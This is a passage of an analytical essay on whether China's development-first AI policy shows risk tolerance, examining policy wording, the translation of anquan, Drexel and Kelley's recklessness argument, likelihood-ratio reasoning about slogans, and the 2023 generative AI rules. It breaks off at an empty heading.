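# China's Development-First AI Policy as Evidence of Risk Tolerance

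## Chinese policy language, the bodies that issue it and the meaning of risk tolerance

The Chinese government both promotes and regulates artificial intelligence (AI), and it presents promotion as the larger task. Under the development-first doctrine, its leaders treat growth and technological progress as the state's main business and as the basis of national security. Some Western writers take this doctrine as a sign that China accepts dangers from AI that other countries would not. Does ranking development first show that a government accepts grave danger?

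Much of the evidence that China's AI policy reflects risk tolerance is verbal. The headline of Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), an interview with the scientist Gong Ke, includes the slogan "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展才是最大的不安全). In its AI+ initiative, the State Council (2025), China's central government, told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy and society, and set adoption targets for 2027 and 2030. Another policy formula, 统筹发展和安全, means that officials should pursue development and security together. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, translates it as an "integrated approach to development and security".

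### Who speaks for China

The Communist Party directs the state. Xi Jinping, its general secretary, and the Politburo, a committee of about two dozen senior leaders, set the general direction of policy, and the ministries work out what it requires. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the origins of the first Chinese AI rules and found that Xi had set the direction without managing the details, as he did with Covid controls. Many provisions came from think tanks and academics. A remark by Xi is therefore good evidence of where policy is heading, but not of what a particular rule will contain.

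The State Council, roughly comparable to the US cabinet, sits below the Party leadership, while the National People's Congress passes laws. The ministries compete with one another. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), whose main job is controlling online content, drafted the first AI rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) uses the order of signatures on regulations as one measure of the two bodies' relative influence. The NDRC signed the generative AI rules of July 2023 second, after the CAC and before five other bodies. Two years later the State Council made the NDRC coordinator of AI+. An NDRC official who praises rapid adoption is doing the agency's job, as is a CAC official who warns about chatbots.

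The Ministry of State Security, which handles counter-espionage, treats everyday technology as a source of leaks. According to a post on the newsletter csloh, it has warned citizens that they could breach state security by using scanning apps. The Foreign Ministry speaks mainly to foreigners. In October 2023 it published the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), which uses a variant of the balancing formula, "equal weight to development and security". The ministry did not sign the main domestic AI rules. Singer and Sheehan write that when Chinese and American officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical specialists, the Chinese delegation leaned towards foreign affairs officials, and the talks stalled.

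Party journals and state media relay the Party line. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, *Qiushi* is the Party's theory journal, and the news agency Xinhua belongs to the State Council. Scholars have more freedom to offer ideas, within limits the Party sets, but they don't make the decisions. Sheehan found public debate about AI rules unusually open by Chinese standards, and when academics and companies objected to the CAC's first draft of its generative AI rules in 2023, the CAC took up many of their suggestions.

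### How the texts rank

Chinese policy documents differ in legal force and in political authority, and a document with more of one may have less of the other. A ministry's rules can bind a company that a Party Congress report never mentions, but the ministry would not write rules that contradict the report. The ranking below is rough.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
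| Party Congress report, plenum decision, five-year plan | The leadership as a body | The agreed line for Party and state |
| Law | National People's Congress | Binding duties across the country |
| State Council opinions, such as the AI+ document | The central government | Instructions to ministries and provinces |
| Ministry measures, such as the 2023 generative AI rules | The CAC and its co-signatories | Binding duties for the companies they cover |
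| Technical standards | Standards bodies, several of them close to the CAC | Detailed methods of compliance |
| *People's Daily* editorial, then commentator article | The newspaper, with Central Committee approval | An institutional view |
| Signed essay by an official | The author | One informed view among several |
| Scholar's essay, interview or headline | The author and the editor | An opinion that editors were willing to print |

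The documents in the top row carry authority because of the work that goes into them. Wang notes that drafters of a Party Congress report work for a year and receive several thousand recommendations for revision. The word "opinions" in the third row misleads English readers, because these texts are closer to orders than to views. OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* describes them as roadmaps that ministries, companies and research institutes must comply with. An idea can also move up the table. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan described AI+ as a "policy meme", a rallying cry without assigned duties. In August the State Council issued a numbered document on it.

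The sources at the bottom of the table take widely different positions. Gong Ke's interview appeared on 28 October 2026. Eight days later, in Guangming Online's *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (2026), the AI researcher Zeng Yi rejected the idea of trading development against safety, saying research had shown that a model can become very safe with no real loss of problem-solving ability. Zeng had gone further in February, when he argued in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should be the top priority, though the editors added that his views were not necessarily theirs. China can therefore seem impatient or highly cautious depending on which of the two is quoted. Even Gong's headline begins by stating that AI development "must be unified with" safety, but quotations of the slogan leave that part out.

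### Tifa, the fixed wordings

A tifa (提法) is a fixed official wording that Chinese officials must repeat exactly, so any change to it is a signal. The journalist Qian Gang, in China Media Project's *Watchwords: the life of the party* (2012), stressed that the Party always uses these phrases deliberately. According to Wang, a tifa carries a political judgement in fixed words, originates with a leader or leading body, appears in Party documents, and often joins two aims that seem to conflict. The balancing formula meets all four criteria. It is less clear whether the slogan about not developing qualifies. Singer and Sheehan call it a turn of phrase common in Party circles and cite it as the title of an article by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, but by Wang's criteria a popular saying is not a tifa unless it has a leader's authority.

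Even a genuine tifa is weak evidence of what the person using it believes. Officials show loyalty by repeating their leaders' wording, a practice called biaotai (表态), and silence can look like defiance. Wang quotes a local official who explained that a report to superiors must mention the projects those superiors have designated, whatever else it contains. Senior Party writers have complained of "false loyalty". Officials who dread advanced AI will therefore use the same wording, when it is expected of them, as officials who have never thought about it.

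On 17 July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI was like a "thousand-li horse", the legendary fast horse of Chinese proverb, and should run both fast and steadily. The next day, Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026) explained the metaphor and added a sentence of its own: the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must hold to beneficial ends, the more precisely they must regulate, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. In August People's Daily published *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马* (2026), whose title means "Ride the thousand-li horse of AI well". In September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. ifeng's *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展，要学会既‘踩油门’又‘踩刹车’* (2026) reports that on 15 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a journalist's question with the Xinhua sentence,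 word for word.

The repetition suggests that people with authority over official wording had approved a reference to loss of control. That is useful evidence about policy, but it doesn't show whether Guo worries about the risk. Similarly, when an official repeats that growth comes first, we can't infer how much danger that official would accept for it.

Counting words does not help either. Many analysts inferred a shift in priorities because the word for security appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017. Wang rejects this method, as did the Party's own *Study Times* in 2012. He looks instead for new wording and for officials who fail to repeat it, as they did for six years after Xi first tried to rank security equally with development. But analysts can usually recognise such a silence only after it ends. Party leaders also argue internally and publish the outcome,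 so a Politburo dispute over the dangers of AI could leave little trace in print.

### Anquan, safety and security

The meaning of both the slogan and the formula depends on the word anquan (安全). The translator of the AI+ document for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the word covers both "safety", meaning protection from accidental harm, and "security", meaning protection from deliberate harm. The translator chose between them case by case. Another translator used "security" through most of CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper 2019 Edition* (2019).

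Translating anquan as "safety" or "security" can change an argument. With "safety", the slogan means that holding AI back is more hazardous than building it, which sounds careless about accidents. If anquan means security, the point is that a country that falls behind becomes vulnerable to others, a common strategic view in any country. Security is the more natural reading in a phrase about national development, but that does not rule out safety. In Caixin's summary of the interview, Gong argues that people cannot insist on absolute anquan and stand still as a result, and that engineers should build ethical norms into their designs. He is plainly also thinking there about the technology's hazards.

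The State Council's AI+ document has a paragraph on risk that lists the opacity of "black-box" models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true) and algorithmic bias. English-speaking engineers would normally call all of these safety problems, but the paragraph's English heading is "Boost security capability levels", which suggests hackers and spies.

In official usage, anquan also includes political security, meaning the safety of Communist Party rule and of the political system. The People's Daily article *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) promises in its title that high-level anquan will escort AI's development, and opens by calling AI a key variable for national security. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in such a text may think of laboratory tests for dangerous model behaviour, when the text is at least as much about the survival of the state.

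### Tolerance, perception and exposure

Risk tolerance is how much danger an actor knowingly accepts in return for a benefit. Risk perception is how likely and how severe the actor believes the danger to be. Exposure is the danger the actor actually faces.

Risk tolerance is the willingness to accept a known risk, which is different from the amount of danger a person faces. A driver who speeds on a dry motorway and knows the odds has a high tolerance for risk. Another driver who keeps to the limit because he does not know the road is icy may be in more danger, but he has not accepted that risk and would slow down if someone told him about the ice. A woman who drives slowly along a mountain track with no barrier may be the most careful of the three and still the most likely to die.

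The leaders of a government that pushes AI into hospitals, factories and ministries may understand a grave danger and accept it, or they may think the danger remote. The government's actual exposure depends on other factors, such as how capable its models are, what powers people give them and how well the safeguards work. The leaders' reasoning matters because a government that had underestimated the danger would respond to new evidence of it, while one that had already decided to take the chance might not.

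Regulators' behaviour raises the same difficulty as their words. The CAC eased its approach to chatbots somewhat between 2023 and 2025, which looks like greater risk tolerance. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may instead have concluded that a chatbot's slip about Taiwan or Tiananmen reaches one user at a time, while a forbidden post on social media can reach millions. If so, officials judged the danger to be smaller but were no more willing to accept danger than before. The benefit of taking the risk had also grown. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023, and a government under that pressure may take a risk it would refuse in a boom.

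Xi told a Politburo study session in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. It is therefore hard to argue that the leadership sees no danger, although the phrase does not specify which danger he meant.

### Four kinds of danger

Tolerance is always tolerance of something in particular, and Chinese texts about AI risk refer to at least four different things:

- Harm from content, such as deepfakes and fraud. Chen Gang, Party secretary of the Guangxi region, named deepfakes, along with privacy leaks and biased algorithms, at a meeting with South-East Asian ministers in September 2026, where he also said that countries must learn to use both accelerator and brake.
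- Threats to political security, such as a chatbot that questions Party rule or the official position on Taiwan.
- Accidents in use, such as a hallucinated diagnosis or a faulty automated decision.
- Loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

A state can be strict about one of these and relaxed about another. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, examined four Chinese texts in 2024, and Creemers concluded that Beijing put managing risk first where undesirable content or national security affected the integrity of the regime. Few governments are less tolerant of threats to the regime, so a general claim that China is "risk-tolerant" cannot be right if it includes them.

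Western observers disagree about how far Chinese concern extends beyond politics. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that China cares about the same safety risks as his own side. Alex Colville of the China Media Project responded by citing CAC standards from March of that year, which require developers to guard against 31 main risks and put violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standards. This is strong evidence that the CAC, an agency that exists to control content, puts political security first. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, since a regulator can have that priority and still worry about AI systems that people can't correct.

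The charge of recklessness is serious mainly because of the danger of losing control of AI, which entered Chinese policy debate late. According to Singer and Sheehan, "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until late 2022, after which a growing number of senior academics and experts close to the government began to raise catastrophic risks. Whether official texts mention loss of control now depends on the issuer. The State Council's paragraph on risk in the AI+ document does not mention it, but the sentence that Guo repeated to the foreign press a year later includes a separate clause on it.

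## The argument from development-first policy to recklessness, and how to test it

In May 2023 the magazine Foreign Affairs published a detailed case that China is reckless with AI. Its authors, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, recalled that the worst nuclear accident of the Cold War happened at a power station, Chernobyl, while the superpowers were preoccupied with each other's weapons. They feared an AI accident of the same kind, such as an AI-powered cyberattack that spreads out of control, and thought it most likely in China. Put as strongly as their evidence allows, the argument runs:

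1. The Chinese government puts development first and wants to lead the world in AI by 2030.
2. Its earlier campaigns to speed up progress have ended in disasters, and officials have hidden many of them.
3. Its institutions punish people who report bad news, so leaders learn of danger late and the public cannot press for reform.
4. A country that is trying to catch up usually takes more risk than the country it is chasing.
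5. China will therefore take risks with AI that other countries would refuse, and will handle an accident badly when one comes.

Only the first premise depends on official language. Drexel and Kelley support it with China's national plans and the tens of billions of dollars its government invests in AI each year. Many governments want to lead in AI, so this premise shows little by itself. The rest of the argument concerns history, institutions and rivalry between states, and doesn't depend on any Chinese official having said that not developing is the greatest insecurity.

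### China's disaster record

Drexel and Kelley list many disasters. An estimated 30 million people starved between 1959 and 1961 during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise rapidly. Officials who covered up the early signs helped turn a bad harvest into mass famine. In 1996 a rocket from China's hurried commercial launch industry crashed into a town and killed an unknown number of people. In the 1990s at least a million people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed reports of the infections for years, and many of them were later promoted.

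The Chinese government hid the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on public health measures meant to prevent another cover-up. Yet after the first recorded Covid case in Wuhan, in December 2019, the government took until 20 January to admit that the disease could spread between people. By then, seven million people had travelled out of the city.

Drexel and Kelley argue that accidents in the United States reach the news and lead to new rules, while in China the state limits the coverage, so neither citizens nor officials learn much. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, for example, the authorities buried the wreckage. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia" and use it to explain a 2022 Ipsos survey in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

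The evidence of concealment is the best part of the case because the institutions responsible still exist. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley said that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection. An engineer who finds something alarming in a Chinese laboratory therefore has reason to keep quiet, whatever the current policy slogan. Kelley also thought that few people in China were speaking about the dangers of AI, but this has changed since 2023. According to a column in the Jewish World Review, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. However, publishing research is much safer than reporting an employer's accident.

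The evidence that haste leads to disaster is weaker. Drexel and Kelley chose programmes that failed. To estimate how often hurried Chinese programmes end badly, they would also have to count the successful ones, and they would need the same figures for other countries to make a comparison. Some of their cases also support more than one interpretation. He Jiankui, the scientist who secretly made the first gene-edited babies in 2018, went to prison, although by their account the government turned against him only after an international outcry. After concealing Covid at first, China imposed some of the world's strictest controls for most of three years, which shows that a government can be slow to admit a danger and still be very unwilling to accept it afterwards.

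Disaster amnesia also differs from recklessness. If censorship has kept people from learning about past accidents, they will underestimate the danger of new technology, and Drexel and Kelley write that people in China see experimental technologies as largely risk-free. This is evidence that people perceive little risk, but only weak evidence that they would tolerate risks they recognized.

The claim about challengers has a different limitation. It would apply to any country that was behind, whatever its political system, and would stop applying to China if Chinese laboratories caught up.

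Drexel has made this charge several times. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), he and Caleb Withers warned of an "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China", which they attributed to the Party's push to accelerate AI, its record in crises and its censorship of accidents. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel judged that China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" was probably the greatest risk. He concluded that the United States had to extend its lead as far as possible.

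By June 2026 Drexel had moved to the Hudson Institute and changed his emphasis. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel 2026), he still held that American companies pay much more attention to safety than Chinese ones. But he described American safety efforts as often "only window dressing", and he criticised Washington's fixation on technical dominance.

His comparison of the companies has some support from people who disagree with him about China. Kwan Yee Ng works for Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that considers China more serious about AI safety than many Westerners suppose. On a Carnegie Council podcast in 2024, she said that Chinese companies had largely been more passive than Western ones in regulating themselves on frontier risks. She also said that concern about safety in the Chinese government was genuine and existed alongside the wish for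 growth and social stability.

### Rival explanations of the same words

The development slogans have at least five possible explanations consistent with all these facts. The one that fits the charge of recklessness is that Chinese leaders see a catastrophic danger and accept it. Drexel and Kelley quote Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, who praised his government's willingness to live with AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians". The remark suggests tolerance of unspecified risks, but a government may tolerate self-driving car crashes without accepting a threat to the whole population.

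Leaders may instead think the danger is small or distant. Lily Kuo suggests in The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that Americans fit every new development into a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms human experts in most fields, but that China's political leaders do not start from that conclusion. Another contributor, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. People who expect AGI to emerge slowly have less reason to fear a sudden loss of control.

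Some officials also worry more about other dangers. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks that did not mention human extinction, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Chen's main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could destabilise society.

A third possibility is that leaders fear falling behind more than they fear AI. *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia as saying that Beijing treats AI as a "core sovereignty capability". If so, Chinese leaders might consider advanced AI very dangerous and still judge that depending on American AI would be worse.

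Leaders may also believe that only an advanced country can make AI safe, since engineers cannot easily study the failures of a model that nobody in their country can build. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see American companies as doing the hard work of alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and expect to benefit from it. A laboratory that believes this can hurry without thinking itself reckless, though it may be mistaken.

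Finally, the words may be a routine show of loyalty.

More than one explanation may be correct, since different people in China have different reasons. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is devoted to building AGI. An official who promotes AI in factories may never think about AGI. Two hypothetical events would still distinguish between most of the explanations.

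| Explanation | If strong evidence of catastrophic danger appeared | If the United States verifiably slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders see the danger and accept it | They would carry on | They would carry on and try to take the lead |
| Leaders think the danger small or distant | They would reconsider | They would see little reason to slow down |
| Leaders fear falling behind more | They would carry on while their rivals did | They would have a reason to slow down too |
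| Leaders think only an advanced country can make AI safe | They would do more safety research and keep building | They would try to catch up before slowing down |
| The words are routine | The words predict nothing | The words predict nothing |

### What a slogan is worth as evidence

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it. All the probabilities in the example below are invented for illustration.

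Suppose the Chinese government is either "tolerant" of catastrophic AI risk or "cautious" about it, with even odds at the start. A tolerant government would very probably use the slogan that not developing is the greatest insecurity, say with probability 0.95. A cautious government might use it with probability 0.80, because it also wants growth and its officials also like familiar phrases. A tolerant government is therefore about 1.19 times as likely to use the slogan (0.95 ÷ 0.80). Seeing the slogan raises the probability that the government is tolerant from 50% to only about 54% (1.19 ÷ 2.19).

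Now suppose regulators stop the release of a profitable model because it has a dangerous capability. This would be expensive, and a risk-tolerant government would rarely do it, so assume a probability of 0.10. For a cautious government, assume 0.40, since even a cautious government might never face the choice. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, which lowers the probability that the government is risk-tolerant from 50% to 20%.

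The same assumptions determine what to conclude when the slogan or the halt is missing:

| Observation | Probability if tolerant | Probability if cautious | Likelihood ratio | Belief in "tolerant", from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials use the slogan | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Officials never use it | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Regulators halt a costly release | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 20% |
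| No halt occurs | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 60% |

With these numbers, the absence of a halt is stronger evidence of risk tolerance than the slogan is. This holds only if outsiders would have heard about a halt, which is doubtful in a country that censors news of accidents. If officials had never used the slogan, that would have been as strong evidence against risk tolerance as a halt.

China's disaster record affects the starting odds. A reader who finds that record convincing might begin at 80% for "tolerant". The slogan would raise that to 83%, while a halt would lower it to 50%. This reader's worry comes almost entirely from the disaster record.

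A hundred uses of the slogan add little evidence beyond the first, because officials who repeat a phrase out of loyalty would do so just as readily under a cautious government as under a tolerant one. The likelihood ratio for each repetition is therefore close to 1, and belief in "tolerant" stays near 54%. Multiplying even odds by 1.19 a hundred times would give odds of tens of millions to one in favour of "tolerant", but that calculation is valid only if each use is independent evidence.

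Reassuring statements deserve the same skepticism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collects statements by Xi and other prominent Chinese figures in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. A risk-tolerant government that hoped to look responsible would make many of the same statements. Kelley told Webster that China's support for international standards raised the question "Is it all for show?" That is a fair doubt, but anyone who dismisses Chinese warnings because they are only words should also dismiss Chinese slogans about growth.

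Drexel and Kelley also discount China's AI regulations, arguing that many of them serve only to keep companies obedient and competitive. This is reasonable for censorship rules, since a risk-tolerant government would write those too. But if strict rules are taken as evidence of a desire for control and loose rules as evidence of recklessness, no rule could count against the charge of recklessness. A fair test would specify in advance what a cautious government would do that a risk-tolerant one would not.

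### Observations that would tell more

An observation discriminates well between the hypotheses when the action is costly and the government would have little reason to take it except fear of grave danger. Several would qualify:

- **A halt for non-political reasons.** Regulators could block or withdraw a valuable Chinese model because it helps people make pathogens, for example. A halt over forbidden political content would say nothing about catastrophic risk.
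- **The handling of a serious Chinese accident.** Prompt publication and protection for whoever reported it would count against the charge, and arrests and silence would support it. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that in September 2026 the White House announced a channel between the two governments for incidents involving superintelligence. If China used it to disclose an incident of its own, that would be strong evidence against the pattern that Drexel and Kelley describe.
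- **Outside testers with the power to stop a release.** In June 2026 an analyst at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, warned in Huanqiu of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. He wanted third-party checks and mandatory filing for major models, with stricter thresholds for those that could help build biological weapons. The article shows that Chinese media will print such warnings, but adopting the proposals would be much better evidence.
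- **The answer to a verifiable offer of mutual limits.** If China refused limits that bound both countries and did not lock in the American lead, fear of falling behind would be a poor explanation. Its rejection of American proposals in September 2026 is less informative, because a cautious government that was behind might also refuse to freeze the gap.
- **Conduct as the gap closes.** If Chinese companies are hurrying because they are behind, they should become more careful as they catch up.
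- **Private records.** Minutes in which regulators discussed how much danger to accept would be worth more than many speeches.

*Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, points to China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration had made them available. The refusal is evidence against an all-out race to AGI, since a country in such a race would presumably have bought the chips. But it is weak evidence about risk tolerance, because a government that wanted to build up its own chip industry might refuse them however much danger it was willing to accept.

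China's AI safety body, CnAISDA, is similarly ambiguous evidence of risk tolerance. A cautious government might create such a body as a first step, but so might a risk-tolerant one that wanted it for show. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, rather than an agency that governs AI. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

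### The argument that America cannot slow down

American AI policy partly depends on which explanation is right. Thompson often hears people argue that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't do so unless China slows down too. They conclude that America can't slow down, because China won't.

The statement about China was accurate as a description in late 2026. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported in July that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a call for Washington to help pace the race, while Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow. In September both Trump and Xi rejected the idea, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

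But the argument needs the stronger claim that China would keep going whatever America did. That would follow if Chinese leaders saw the danger and accepted it. If they mainly fear falling behind, their refusal to stop depends partly on America's, and an official in Beijing could make the same four-step argument about America.

Sheehan told Thompson that this "prisoner's dilemma" is real. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. But Sheehan doubts the view, held by some in Washington, that superintelligence would give either country a decisive and lasting advantage. If winning brings a smaller advantage, a country loses less by slowing down first.

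People also draw opposite conclusions from China's speed in copying American advances. Huey Meei Chang, in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, cited that speed to question whether the United States was far enough ahead to slow down for safety. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, argues that if China can eventually copy or steal every major breakthrough, a permanent race is "a recipe for disaster". Chang is right that a short lead leaves little time for a pause, but if Rogoff is right, the United States will not gain a longer lead by racing.

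Even if America cannot slow down, that does not mean it must give up safety rules. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that working with China on AI safety is in the United States' security interest and requires neither trusting China nor slowing American development. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, points out that Chinese AI companies took off after Beijing had regulated AI. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that regulating AI means losing the race, though it does not prove that the rules helped. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that people are using the supposed arms race to justify abandoning long-established limits on acceptable risk, and cites Drexel and Kelley's article as an example.

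Drexel and Kelley's fear, an accident in China that would spread beyond its borders, also differs from the one that dominates in Washington. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to a page from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. A longer American lead might reassure Bessent, but it would not prevent an accident in China. If countries that are behind take more risks, as Drexel and Kelley believe, a longer lead could make one more likely.

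## Where "not developing is the greatest insecurity" comes from

On 13 July 2023 the Chinese government published its rules for generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code. The next day the business magazine Caijing published an article about them by the legal scholar Zhang Linghan. Its title referred to six highlights of the rules and ended with 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". Singer and Sheehan translate the slogan as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

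That translation reflects only one of the two senses of anquan. Caixin's headline for its interview with Gong Ke adds the character 才, which makes the sentence sound like a correction, as in "the real insecurity lies in *not* developing." All these versions leave unstated what the country should develop and who would be insecure if it didn't.

### Earlier uses

The idea is older than Zhang Linghan's article. In late March 2023, Elon Musk and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which Murray quotes in an article for the University of California, warned of "digital minds" that not even their creators could reliably control. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, rejected the proposal on the social network Weibo. He wrote that not developing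 such models would be the biggest risk to security, because the models would bring a new round of industrial change (Liu 2023, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*).

Zhou was answering a warning about loss of control, so his post is better evidence for the charge of recklessness than Zhang's headline. Five weeks earlier, he had predicted that ChatGPT would probably become self-aware and threaten humanity within two to three years, as Shi (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*. If he held both opinions at once, he saw a catastrophic danger and accepted it. But according to Liu's headline, Zhou said it was too early to worry, so he may have changed his mind or never meant the prediction very seriously.

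Zhou doesn't seem to have feared that the pause would hold China back. In the South China Morning Post, Jiang quotes him as saying that China was two years behind GPT-4 and that a moratorium would not stop it from developing its own models. Zhou is also an entrepreneur, so his post is weak evidence of what China's leaders would accept.

The idea also appears in a positive form in remarks on economic policy and Asian security that did not concern AI. Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has attended a symposium on the economy chaired by Premier Li Qiang, told a meeting of economists that China must not sacrifice development for security. In the speech, reproduced in Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*, he said that development is the greatest security for a large developing country.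 Xi Jinping had used similar words in May 2014, when he told a summit on Asian security in Shanghai that development was the greatest security for most Asian countries.

The negative form does not appear in any known law, regulation or speech by a senior leader, although a thorough search of Party documents might still find it. Xi's sentence gives some authority only to the positive form.

### What changed between the draft and the final rules

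Zhang Linghan was explaining the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which had changed a great deal in three months. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The law firm Han Kun (2023) compared the draft with the final text clause by clause.

The draft's most difficult demands were that everything a model generated be true and accurate, and that companies guarantee the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. No company could have complied. Every language model sometimes hallucinates, because it produces a likely continuation of a text without checking it against the facts, and nobody can verify all the text used to train one. Kawashima (川島, 2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, a study of how the rules balance regulation and innovation, notes that a strict reading of the draft would have ruled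 out any hallucination. The final text calls for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, in ways that suit the type of service.

| Subject | CAC draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers guarantee truthfulness and accuracy | Providers take effective measures to improve them |
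| Forbidden content that a model generates | Providers filter it and retrain the model within three months | Providers stop it, delete it, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment and filing | Before any service to the public | For services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society |
| Users' real identities | Providers must ask for them | No clause |
| Dependence on the service | Providers guard against it in all users | Providers guard against it in minors |
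| Research and internal use | No exemption | Outside the rules if there is no service to the public in China |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Up to termination of the service, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to suspension of the service, with no fine |
| Issuing bodies | CAC alone | CAC, NDRC and five others |

Some of these concessions are smaller than they look. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, concluded that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously. Kawashima doubts that much had changed, because China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to identify their users. The largest fine in the draft was about $14,000, so removing it would have mattered little to a company the size of Baidu. The power to permanently end a service mattered more, and PwC (2023), in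 a note for clients, points out that the final text drops that too. Penalties under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply, as does criminal liability.

The government also added support for the industry. The draft had one general article in favour of home-grown innovation. The final rules cite the Law on Progress of Science and Technology as part of their legal basis and adopt the principle of giving equal weight to development and security. They encourage companies to share computing power, provide for the gradual opening of public data, and support Chinese work on algorithms and chips. Regulators must adapt their methods to innovation.

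A few provisions became stricter. Companies must prevent discrimination based on health as well as the grounds already in the draft, and any existing model they build on must come from a lawful source. Under a new clause, the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

The political restrictions largely survived. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism. However, the CAC dropped a vague ban on anything that might disturb economic or social order, and tied the remaining list to content that other laws already prohibit. When the rules took effect in August, Teng (2023) described them in Hong Kong Free Press as a watered-down version of the draft that would keep China in the AI race while maintaining firm censorship. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but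 leaves room for innovation* described control as the rules' primary purpose, even after the revisions.

### Who pressed for the changes

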